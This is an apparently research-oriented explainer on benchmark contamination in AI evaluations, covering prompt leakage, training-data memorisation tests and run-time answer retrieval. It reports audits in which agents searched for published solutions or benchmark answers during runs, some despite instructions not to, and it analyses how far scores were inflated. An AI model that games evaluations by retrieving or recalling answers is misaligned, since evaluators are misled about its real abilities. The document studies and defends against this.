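To identify prompt leakage after a run, an investigator needs the exact text the harness sent to the model on every call. The benchmark's published instruction is not enough, because the harness adds to it. A list of tool calls is not enough either, because the agent never has to retrieve evidence that someone already put into the prompt template. Flynt acknowledges that GroundEval's trace misses such evidence.

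If a solution leaked through the system message, an investigator who no longer has that message could easily mistake the run for a clean one. Mohl and colleagues found few natural leaks while developing their transcript scanners, so they planted some. They put the correct solution in a system message on tasks from three benchmarks, then removed that message from the transcripts that the scanners read. The remaining text rarely showed clearly that the model had the solution. The agent often worked through the task anyway, and sometimes it failed with its own solution. In some versions of the experiment, they told the model not to mention what it had received, so an accidental leak might leave more traces.

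When the investigator finds a suspicious sentence in the full prompt, the next step is to rerun the task without it, keeping everything else the same. If the agent passes about as often as before over enough attempts, it probably didn't need the sentence.

A fall in the pass rate is harder to interpret, because the deleted text may have contained something the agent legitimately needed. Suppose the hotel instruction said "Add a function called nights_between that subtracts the calendar dates", and the hidden tests call that function by name. Without that sentence, an agent could diagnose the bug, write a correct function called count_nights and still fail. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the agent had depended on the leak, when it had only lacked the required function name.

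Removing details from a prompt can make the task ambiguous. To create ambiguous tasks for their scanners, Mohl and colleagues had a language model strip output requirements such as file names, formats and size limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 instructions. They checked 15 of the rewritten instructions and judged 13 to be clearly ambiguous or worse. This shows how much the tests rely on such details, but not how often a careful edit would cause ambiguity, since these edits were meant to cause it.

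Instructions can also fail to match the tests even when nothing has been deleted from them. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asked for a PostgreSQL query, while its tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect. Version 2.1 corrected this, along with faults in 27 other tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, while the ranking stayed almost the same. Better wording accounts for only part of that rise, because the revision also fixed outdated software dependencies and raised limits on time and computing resources.

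An investigator can reduce the risk of removing a requirement along with the leak by rewriting the suspect sentence instead of deleting it. For example, "Add a function called nights_between that returns the number of nights" keeps the name that the tests require but leaves out the method. Before the rerun, the investigator should check whether a reasonable agent that reads only the edited prompt would know what form of answer the scorer will accept. The scanner that Mohl and colleagues built for ambiguous answer formats applies the same test. After the rerun, the investigator should read the transcripts of the failures. An agent that subtracts the dates in a function with the wrong name found the bug but didn't know the required name. An agent that is still editing the invoice template when time runs out probably needed the leaked diagnosis.

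## Benchmark material in the training data

Training contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It is harder to establish than a prompt leak because a tester can delete a leaked sentence from a prompt and rerun the task, but has no comparable way to delete one document from a trained model. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, call this contamination internal leakage and distinguish it from external leakage, in which an agent retrieves answers from the web during the run.

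### Degrees of contamination

A model's training data can overlap with a benchmark in several ways, and some give away much more than others. For the hotel task they might look like this:

| What the training data contained | In the hotel task | What the model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | The benchmark's own file, with the instruction and the reference patch | The whole repair, linked to the wording of the task |
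| Question only | The user's bug report, copied to a forum where nobody replied | The wording, but not the cause |
| Paraphrase | A blog post that retells the bug and its repair | The cause and the method, though perhaps not the exact code |
| Source of the task | The library's public repository, including the April 2024 fix | The whole repair, with no sign that it belongs to a benchmark |

Many older benchmarks used sources that revealed less of the test than the sources of software-repair benchmarks do. SQuAD, a reading test, asks questions about Wikipedia passages, so a model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages but not necessarily the questions. Software-repair benchmarks start from published repairs, so their sources contain the answers.

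Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, compared how detectable different kinds of exposure to test items are. They further trained a small open model on ordinary text mixed with four copies each of 200 SQuAD items. Depending on the run, the model saw the exact question and answer, a paraphrase, the same words in shuffled order, or the answer alone. They then tested it on these items and 200 held-out ones, alongside a model further trained on only the ordinary text. Exact copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases a weaker one and shuffled words the weakest. The apparent trace from answers alone was drift in the baseline.

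This ranking reflects how easily each kind of exposure can be detected, not how much it raises a score. A clear paraphrase of a repair might help an agent almost as much as the original code but be harder for an investigator to find.

### Evidence from outside the run

The run's record contains almost nothing about training, so an investigator needs other evidence. The most direct is a dataset manifest, which lists what went into the training data. If the data are also public, the investigator can search them for the benchmark's items, usually by looking for long strings of words that appear in both. This search misses paraphrases. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that it also raises false alarms, because any copy of Wikipedia will match the passages in SQuAD.

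Most companies don't publish their training data. Even so, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) concludes that open documentation of the data is the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is uncontaminated, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

A training cut-off is the date after which a developer collected no more data, so the training data should not include anything published later. The relevant publication date is when the answer first became public, which may be long before the benchmark came out. If a builder released the hotel task in 2026, a model with a 2025 cut-off could still have been trained on the 2024 repair.

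Builders can also plant a marker string, often called a canary string, in every test file. The string is a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, so developers can find and discard any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on a marked file, because the rest is too random to guess. Failure to complete it reveals little, since the model may have trained on the file without memorising the string, or on a copy with the string removed. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that builders password-protect the files they post. Neither measure would help with the hotel repair, because the library's maintainers had no reason to mark or lock their own public code.

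When none of this evidence is available, the investigator can only test how the model behaves.

### Completing a test item from its first half

The simplest behavioural test is to give the model the beginning of a benchmark item and see whether it can supply the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, worked out a standard procedure:

1. Pick ten items at random from one part of a dataset, such as its test questions, and cut each one off partway through.
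2. Tell the model which dataset and which part the item comes from, show it the opening, and ask it to finish the item exactly as it appears there.
3. Compare each completion with the original. One exact match, or two that are nearly exact, marks that part of the dataset as contaminated.

Many datasets draw on web text, so a partial match can occur by chance. To account for this, in another version of the test the model is also prompted for each completion without the dataset's name, to see whether including the name brings its text closer to the original.

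The best version of the test agreed with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and seven datasets. The experts were also judging completions and did not know what OpenAI had trained on, so this agreement is limited evidence that the test is accurate. Golchin and Surdeanu ran a better check by deliberately training GPT-3.5 on three datasets, after which the test found exact copies from all three.

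A match between a model's output and the benchmark text is stronger evidence of contamination when the text is hard to guess. In one published example, a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it" waits at the top, and GPT-4 correctly supplied the next sentence, "The cat waited at the top." A model that had never seen the dataset might well write the same thing. Reproducing an oddly worded code comment would be much better evidence.

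### Scoring how probable the model finds the text

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An investigator with access to those probabilities can look for signs that the model has memorized a benchmark without having it write anything. The investigator feeds in a benchmark item and averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each token, based on the ones before it. Some sentences are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them, so the investigator also scores similar text that was certainly not in the training data. If the benchmark's text scores consistently higher across many items, the model has probably trained on it.

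This method can find memorised data that the completion test misses. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) trained a small open model on an invented series of monthly figures and varied how often each figure appeared in the training text. When each figure appeared five times, the model gave the correct one the highest probability among the candidates 67% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Yet the figures it wrote when prompted had almost no correlation with the correct ones. In the best of four such runs, the model ranked the correct figure first for 29 of 30 months but wrote it for only 5. A failed completion test therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, which is a problem for anyone studying a closed commercial model because the company usually withholds the probabilities.

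The evidence on ordinary text is less encouraging. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard probability scores on nine models, counting Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. The best score for each model reached an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.60. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen seen passage above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. However, the models came out years after 2018 and may have trained on some of the "unseen" passages, which would make the scores look weaker than they are. The paper also reports AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95 from comparing the model's internal activity with and without the passage in its prompt, but this method requires access to the model's internals and cannot prove where any particular answer came from.

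The method may also miss some kinds of training. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the early stages of training directly raise the probability of the training text, whereas later reinforcement learning rewards successful answers. A model could therefore be trained on benchmark questions during reinforcement learning without their text becoming noticeably more probable.

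### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Oren and colleagues devised a test that needs no comparison text. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. When it is, a model that memorised the file may assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, which a model that has never seen the file would do only by chance.

The investigator joins the questions together in their published order and records how probable the model finds the whole sequence. The next step is to shuffle the questions and score them again, many times over. The result is a p-value:

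p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four of them scored as high or higher, p would be 5/100 = 0.05. The numerator and denominator both include the published order itself. If the model had never seen the file, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to score highest, so the published order would do so only once in 100 times. The p-value of 0.01 is this chance, not the probability that the model had never seen the file.

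With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01, however well the model has memorized the file. Oren and colleagues therefore also developed a version of the test that splits the file into about 50 sections. For each section, it subtracts the average score of the shuffled orders from the score of the published order. A t-test then checks whether these differences are above zero on average. If the published order consistently scores above the shuffled average, p can become extremely small, even if many shuffles score higher.

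To try this out, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. They used a fifth model as a control because it had been trained only on medical literature. The clearest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. In nearly 40 tests, a result that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and they treat it as borderline.

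The order test works only if the questions are in an arbitrary order, not numbered or sorted by topic. It also detects only verbatim copies of the benchmark file. It would be useless for the hotel repair, because a model that learned the fix from the library's own history would not have seen the benchmark's tasks in any order.

### How often the tests are right

Zarzecki and colleagues tested three recent methods for detecting benchmark material in training data, outside the controlled conditions in which researchers had developed them. They used more than two dozen models, most of them instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). For most of the models, enough of the training data was public to check the methods' answers. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), though another version of the paper gives 199 correct cases.

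Even 60% overstates how well these methods work. In one set of trials, half the text had been in the training data. For two of the text collections, one method answered "not trained" every time and another answered "trained" every time, so each was right in 8 of 16 cases without distinguishing training text from other text.

The three methods fail for different reasons. LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak probability scores and compares the benchmark with a reference set that the model has not seen. It worked best of the three under controlled conditions, but any other difference between the two sets can look like evidence of training. Zarzecki and colleagues ran it on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data included the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. At all three model sizes, the method flagged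 the training questions of all three benchmarks. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, while labelling every case "not trained" would have been right in 15.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is meant for cases where no suitable reference set exists. It trains a small model to imitate the benchmark's text and uses the imitations as the reference set. When the model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its imitations were so poor that a classifier could usually distinguish them from the real text by wording alone. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases at that scale and in 23 of 32 with far more text, but few benchmarks contain that much.

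The third method, CoDeC, shows the model one item from a dataset and measures whether the model then assigns a higher probability to the next. An example usually raises the probability of unfamiliar material but has little effect on material the model already knows. CoDeC could broadly separate text used in initial training from benchmarks used only for evaluation, but it gave nearly the same scores to the seen and unseen parts of one dataset. It is therefore more useful for finding an unusual model among many than for showing that a particular benchmark is uncontaminated.

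*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that signs of contamination can fade after further training.

A negative result therefore needs careful reading. Shihab and colleagues point out that "no evidence of contamination" can mean either that the benchmark is clean or that the test was too weak to notice. They give an approximate formula for the smallest share of contaminated items that a test can be expected to find, if it is to raise false alarms 5% of the time and succeed 80% of the time:

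smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the difference between the test's average scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen scores. With e = 0.5, a test could be expected to detect contamination on a benchmark of 500 tasks only if the model had seen at least 22% of them. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the share would be 53%. These numbers are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found that sample sizes planned with this formula were unreliable when they were small. They recommend simulating the actual test beforehand. Even so, many agent benchmarks are so small that a model could have seen a large part of one without a statistical test detecting it.

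### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Statistical tests check for contamination across a whole dataset. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for evidence that models had memorized individual tasks. It found such evidence, and also many faulty tests in the benchmark. The two findings are easy to confuse because OpenAI gave both as reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark.

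The evidence of memory came from GPT-5 questioning GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the corrected rule for valid usernames exactly. Opus named the file and method that one fix changed and quoted a code comment word for word. The published GPT-5.2 example is a little weaker because its prompt already mentioned that the bug involved a missing username. However, the real fix also checks for a missing password, and GPT-5.2 supplied that part itself.

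GPT-5 had the reference patch while it asked these questions, so it could have revealed answers. OpenAI used another model to check the strong cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The examples do not show how many percentage points memory added to any model's score, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

The finding about faulty tests concerns 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

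- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of the implementation that the task never specified.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

This comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these tasks for being hard to pass.

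On their own, faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, whereas memorisation raises them. The two interact when a model remembers something that a faulty test requires. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. An agent that fixes the bug but gives the function any other name will fail, though it can pass if it remembers the original fix. The audit started looking for memorised solutions because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Passing a task with an unguessable requirement is better evidence of memorisation than passing a fair one.

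OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete patch. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. It then withdrew its recommendation, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

### Whether the memory explains the result

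A model that remembers a benchmark's answers may not need them. Kotawala tried to measure how much of one apparent skill came from recall by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the mood of the US stock market in a given month, given only the date. The ratings correlated at 0.74 with the market's actual return above that of a risk-free investment. A researcher could easily interpret that correlation as good financial judgement.

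But Sonnet could also state the returns from memory, and the returns it recalled had a correlation of 0.97 with the published figures. When Kotawala statistically removed from the ratings everything the recalled returns could predict, the correlation with the real market fell from 0.74 to 0.02.

The striking drop doesn't prove that the model based its ratings on recalled returns. Those returns were almost identical to the real ones, so removing them would remove nearly anything that followed the market, whatever its source. The model might have drawn on news reports of a crash in its training data rather than the figure for that month. Kotawala also cautions that the study's worst-case calculation gives only an upper limit on the leak and neither establishes nor rules out a strong one. But the model was given only a date, so its ratings must have come from something it learned in training,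 and they are no evidence that it could forecast a month its training data doesn't cover.

Kotawala also asked for the returns of 14 recent months, close to the models' likely training cut-offs. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a figure in 57% of cases and Sonnet in 21%, and those figures were still nearly perfect. One would expect models answering from memory to refuse many of these months and get the rest right, although Sonnet's 21% is only about three months.

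### Fresh tasks

Evaluators can write new tasks if old ones may be contaminated. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems along with their dates, so evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cut-off. If the model does much worse on the later problems, it may have memorised the earlier ones.

But the new problems may simply be harder. Even parts of a single benchmark can differ in difficulty or style, and Zarzecki and colleagues attribute the false alarms on OLMo 2 to such differences. Ganhotra cites a study of two older programming benchmarks that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Memorization could produce such a gap, but common problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

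A second model can help separate the explanations if its training ended before either set of tasks became public. Suppose the model under investigation scores 70% on the old tasks and 55% on the new ones, while this older model scores 40% and 35%. The older model can't have memorised either set, so its 5-point drop suggests the new tasks are somewhat harder. The model under investigation dropped 15 points, and the extra 10 could be due to memorisation. This assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by about the same number of points, which may not hold if one is much stronger. The comparison is more convincing with several older models, or with new tasks that the same people wrote to the same specification.

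New tasks can also end up in training data over time. Ganhotra reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this was surely real progress, but OpenAI warned in its launch material for GPT-5.5 of evidence of memorisation on that benchmark.

Keeping the tasks private slows contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. OpenAI has experts privately write the tasks for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, and says that this is expensive but increasingly necessary. Ganhotra objects to OpenAI reporting 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming benchmark without saying what it contained or how anyone had checked it. Outsiders can't tell whether the internal benchmark's tests are as faulty as those in SWE-bench Verified.

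## Answers found during the run

An agent can also find benchmark questions or answers during the evaluation, for instance by web search. This is called run-time contamination. On the hotel task, the agent might search for the wording of the bug report and open the maintainers' April 2024 repair. A training cut-off doesn't prevent this, because a model that finished training in 2023 can still read a page from 2024.

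Unlike training contamination, run-time contamination usually leaves clear evidence in the transcript. An investigator can read the search query, the page it returned and what the agent did next. The evaluator can then block the page and repeat the task.

Answers found during a run are harder to trace when the developer keeps the agent's search history private. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, could get only the final answer, a summary and a list of visited pages from commercial research agents. They could check whether a listed page contained the answer, but not how the agent had used it.

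### Where agents find answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (August 2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, named the problem "search-time contamination". They tested search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many subjects; SimpleQA, a set of factual questions; and GPQA, a graduate-level science test whose builders call it "Google-proof". For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark's own dataset, including the answers, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning.

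When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Those questions were 3% of the total, so the overall score would fall by less than half a percentage point. They think this matters mainly on hard benchmarks such as HLE, where a 1% change can alter the models' ranking. Their further experiments suggested that Hugging Face was not the only source of answers.

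Pang and colleagues later documented agents finding correct answers in research papers that discussed individual benchmark questions and in logs from earlier evaluations. In one case, an agent opened a published transcript of a different agent working on the same question. Such a transcript can contain the earlier agent's searches and evidence as well as its answer.

Publishing transcripts lets other people check for contamination, which is why Han and colleagues released their complete logs, but a later agent may find the answers in those logs. Wang and colleagues want dataset sites to make users register before downloading a benchmark and to forbid them from redistributing it. The same arrangement might work for transcripts.

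### Finding an answer and needing it

An agent that finds an answer may not need it. Wang and colleagues studied this on six medical benchmarks, whose questions appear on many exam-preparation sites and forums. They distinguished three levels of leakage:

- The search results include an address that suggests a benchmark source, such as a dataset site.
- A page contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
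- A page contains both the question and its answer.

To find cases of the third kind, they had another model read what the agent retrieved. On the one benchmark where people had also labelled the cases, this check found 83% of the leaked answers and produced no false positives.

The table gives the results for Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on a benchmark called MedMCQA.

| What the agent's searches turned up | Questions | Accuracy |
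|---|---|---|
| No sign of the benchmark | 533 | 90.2% |
| A suspicious address only | 934 | 84.4% |
| The question without its answer | 115 | 61.7% |
| The question with its answer | 324 | 97.5% |
| The question alone at one step and with its answer at another | 183 | 90.2% |

The agent did best when it found the answer, but it also did well when its searches turned up nothing suspicious. It did worst when it found only the question, probably because hard questions lead to longer searches, which give the agent more chances to come across a benchmark page. If so, the groups differ in difficulty as well as in exposure, although Wang and colleagues assume that they are about equally hard.

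This weakens their main finding that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap, on 149 HLE questions, between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on the questions without a suspicious search result. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, so those answers added at most 2 points to its overall score.

Comparing an agent's answers before and after a leak avoids some of this difficulty. On MedMCQA, the agent's tentative answer was right 19% of the time at the step where an answer leaked and 79% of the time at the next step. Part of that rise is artificial, because the researchers counted a step with no tentative answer as wrong. They also noticed that a website might list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which could lead the agent to choose the wrong option until it corrected itself a step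 or two later. Such an error is good evidence that the agent was relying on the page.

An agent can come across many of the answers during a run and gain little from them. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, was tested on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. That net difference of two questions includes any help from legitimate searching. However, Gemini may have learned some of the answers in training, since MedQA dates from 2021 and many sites have copied it.

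### Blocking the answers

Turning off search also removes legitimate information, so it can't show how much of a score comes from leaked answers. Pang and colleagues left search on and added safeguards against leaks. These filter out known benchmark pages and searches that name a benchmark, and stop the agent from reading local answer files. They compared five open models with and without the safeguards on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web.

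| Model | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, leaks open | Accuracy on those runs, leaks blocked | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |

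The last column is close to the product of two numbers:

fall in overall score ≈ share of runs with leakage × fall in accuracy on those runs

For Agents-A1, this is 0.112 × 45.1 = 5.1 points. The share of runs with leakage measures how often the agent sought benchmark answers, and the fall in accuracy measures how much it depended on them. Apodex-mini sought answers more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its accuracy on those runs fell by only 4.8 points when it couldn't reach them, compared with 25.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Someone comparing only the leakage rates would wrongly conclude that Apodex-mini's score was more inflated.

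Pang and colleagues have a stake in this comparison because they built a competing agent, which scored 61.6% with the safeguards on. That is below Agents-A1's original 63.4% but above its corrected 58.3%. Their method still seems fairer than deleting every suspicious pass, because it gives the model a chance to find the answer legitimately.

In one of their transcripts, the agent was asked when a certain African author had worked as a probation officer. It suspected that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a record with the answer, 1988–96, which it then gave. A reviewer who read only those steps would conclude that the agent had copied the answer, but the agent had found the same dates in independent sources earlier in the run.

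These safeguards can't stop a model from using what it already knows. With no search at all, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions, while a group of smaller open-weight models averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.5's broad knowledge and warn that a strong model may think of a likely answer first and use the web only to confirm it. The transcript would then contain good sources and no leaked answer, even though the model had done little of the searching the benchmark is meant to test.

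### Published fixes for old bugs

Programming agents can find answers in places that programmers use every day. On the hotel task, the agent might install the library in the usual way, get the current release and find the April 2024 repair in it. Hamin and Edelman found some agents doing this on SWE-bench Verified and others reading newer versions of the code on GitHub. They attribute a successful solution to such lookups in at least 0.1% of their logs.

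The repository may also contain the fix, if the task's builder left later changes in its version history. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro to the use of this history. Blocking internet access would not have prevented this, because the history comes with the task.

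The two estimates concern different benchmarks and models, and one is a share of all logs while the other is a share of passes. Neither measures how much the scores depended on the answers found, and an evaluator has to block the source and repeat the tasks to measure that, as Dan and colleagues did with GitHub.

### Security puzzles with published solutions

The largest of these audits concerns capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the contestant breaks a cipher or exploits a flaw in a program to recover a secret string, the flag. Contestants often publish their solutions after the competition, so answers to Cybench, a benchmark built from such challenges, are widely available online.

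Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The agents could search the web and open pages. The researchers audited every run but left 23 out of the analysis because Grok 4.20, under one of the prompts, mostly stopped without attempting the tasks.

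A language model first read each transcript for signs of cheating. It tended to miss signs in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the team added a program that searched for suspicious queries and commands. Where their results differed, the model reconsidered its verdict, and a person settled the remaining cases. Looking up a general technique did not count as cheating, but searching for a solution to the particular challenge did, even if the search failed.

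The first prompt did not mention cheating. The standard instruction told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or a published solution. The severe instruction listed forbidden actions and warned that doing any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Prompt | Runs with attempted cheating | Passed | Passed with no sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
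| Standard instruction | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe instruction | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

"Cheating" is a harsh word for the first row, since the agents had a search tool and no instruction against using it to find solutions. NIST also uses the word without requiring that a model broke an explicit rule. Either way, a pass that relies on a published solution is not evidence that the agent can break into a system.

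The results of Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that cheating raised the score by less than the gap between 41.5% and 26.1%, although they attribute the whole gap to cheating. Among the 21 models with valid runs under both prompts, the standard instruction cut the number of passes with signs of cheating from 75 to 30. Total passes barely changed, from 205 to 204, because passes without such signs rose from 130 to 174. It seems the agents could have solved many of the tasks without the published solutions.

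Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. With no instruction, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but 11 of those passes showed signs of cheating, so the paper describes its score as inflated 2.4 times. With the standard instruction, it passed 20 tasks, all without signs of cheating. GPT-5.5 also passed 19 tasks with no instruction. Counting only passes without signs of cheating, GPT-5.5 led Opus 15 to 8 with no instruction but trailed it 17 to 20 with the standard instruction.

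That three-task difference is too small to rank them the other way, because the researchers ran each combination only once and estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance. A clean pass also doesn't rule out memorization, since these challenges are old enough that their solutions may be in the training data.

The severe instruction reduced attempted cheating further, but the pass rate also fell. Some agents may have needed the published solutions, and others may have skipped legitimate steps to avoid failing. Eight models still had at least one pass with signs of cheating. A larger share of the remaining attempts involved looking for answers in the evaluation environment, where evaluators may have left files, instead of on the web. Instructions are therefore an easy first measure, but an evaluator still has to remove the answers.

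### Why NIST's estimate is so much lower

Hamin and Edelman report cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. The most quoted Dreadnode figure, 37.1%, is the share of passes that involved cheating, so the two percentages measure different things. The table converts Dreadnode's counts into comparable measures. It also includes the Meerkat study, cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, which audited several benchmarks and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs.

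| Measure | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, severe instruction | Other audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated passes as a share of all runs | 15.4% | 2.2% | NIST: 0.3% |
| Cheated passes as a share of passes | 37.1% | 5.9% | Meerkat: 3.4% |

On the same measure, Dreadnode's rate with no instruction is still about 50 times NIST's. One reason may be that newer models look up solutions more often. NIST found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the nine other models it tested, most of which are much older than Dreadnode's. Neither study found cheating by DeepSeek's R1-0528, the only model in both. That fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because R1-0528 passed at most one Dreadnode task under any prompt.

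The agents NIST caught had used coding tools to reach the internet, while Dreadnode gave every agent a search tool. A search tool makes solutions easier to find, and an agent may take it as a sign that searching is acceptable.

In Dreadnode's study, different instructions cut cheated passes from 15.4% to 2.2% of runs. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already include rules that discourage cheating. If so, the first prompt in Dreadnode's study would produce more cheating than the prompts in those evaluations.

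The audits also used different standards for counting a case. NIST had AI reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and counted a case only when the average was at least 5. Dreadnode counted any pass in which the agent had tried to look up the solution, even if the search found nothing useful. NIST describes its figure as a lower bound, and the figure would be lower still if its reviewers missed signs in long transcripts, as Dreadnode's did at first.

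Nobody has separated these causes by running the same models with the same tools and the same audit, so neither percentage is a general cheating rate for Cybench. An evaluator who gives a 2026 model a search tool and no rules will probably see a rate closer to Dreadnode's.

### Correcting a score after the run

An evaluator who discovers leaked answers after a run can mark the affected passes wrong or repeat them with the leaks blocked. Anthropic did both with Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model records the corrections, which Anthropic made after an improved check found cases the original check had missed.

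The largest correction was on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions. Anthropic ran it with a single agent and also with a multi-agent system, in which one agent delegates the research to others. On HLE, where the correction was smaller, Anthropic blocks certain websites, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript for retrieved answers, and marks an answer wrong once a person confirms it was retrieved.

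| Evaluation | Passes flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, multi-agent | 11 | Reran them with the leaks blocked; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| BrowseComp, single agent | 3 | Marked all 3 wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| HLE with web access | 3 | Marked all 3 wrong | 53.1% | 53.0% |

The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 recovered protected answers in two BrowseComp tasks.

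Both BrowseComp scores lost three correct answers out of 1,266, but the losses were determined in different ways. In the multi-agent run, all 11 flagged passes had been exposed to a leak, but the system got eight of them right again without it, so only three were removed. In the single-agent run, Anthropic treated every exposed pass as dependent on a leak, so some of those three might also have survived a rerun.

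The choice of method also affects the comparison between the two systems. The multi-agent system led by 2.84 points both before and after the corrections. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the multi-agent system's flagged passes wrong, as it did with the single agent's, the multi-agent system would have scored 85.94% and led by 2.21 points. So 0.63 points of the reported lead come from treating the two systems differently.

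Marking flagged passes as wrong takes little work and ensures that the final score excludes the known leaks. It also penalizes an agent that had already found the answer legitimately, as in the question about the probation officer. A rerun is fairer, but rerunning only the flagged passes biases the score downward, because those passes can become failures while questions the agent failed the first time get no second attempt.

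Some of the fall may be due to chance. If the 11 flagged questions were of average difficulty and the leaks made no difference, a system that answers 86.6% of questions correctly would still get one or two of the 11 wrong on a second attempt, and would get three or more wrong about one time in six. The three lost answers are therefore weak evidence that the system needed the leaks even for those three questions.

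Pang and colleagues partly avoided this bias because they repeated every run with leakage, including the failures, so a question could also go from wrong to right. Anthropic could have estimated the effect of chance by rerunning some unflagged passes under the same conditions, which is the idea behind matched tests of dependence. If those had failed on the second attempt about as often as the flagged ones, the leaks would probably have contributed nothing.

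## Hidden state

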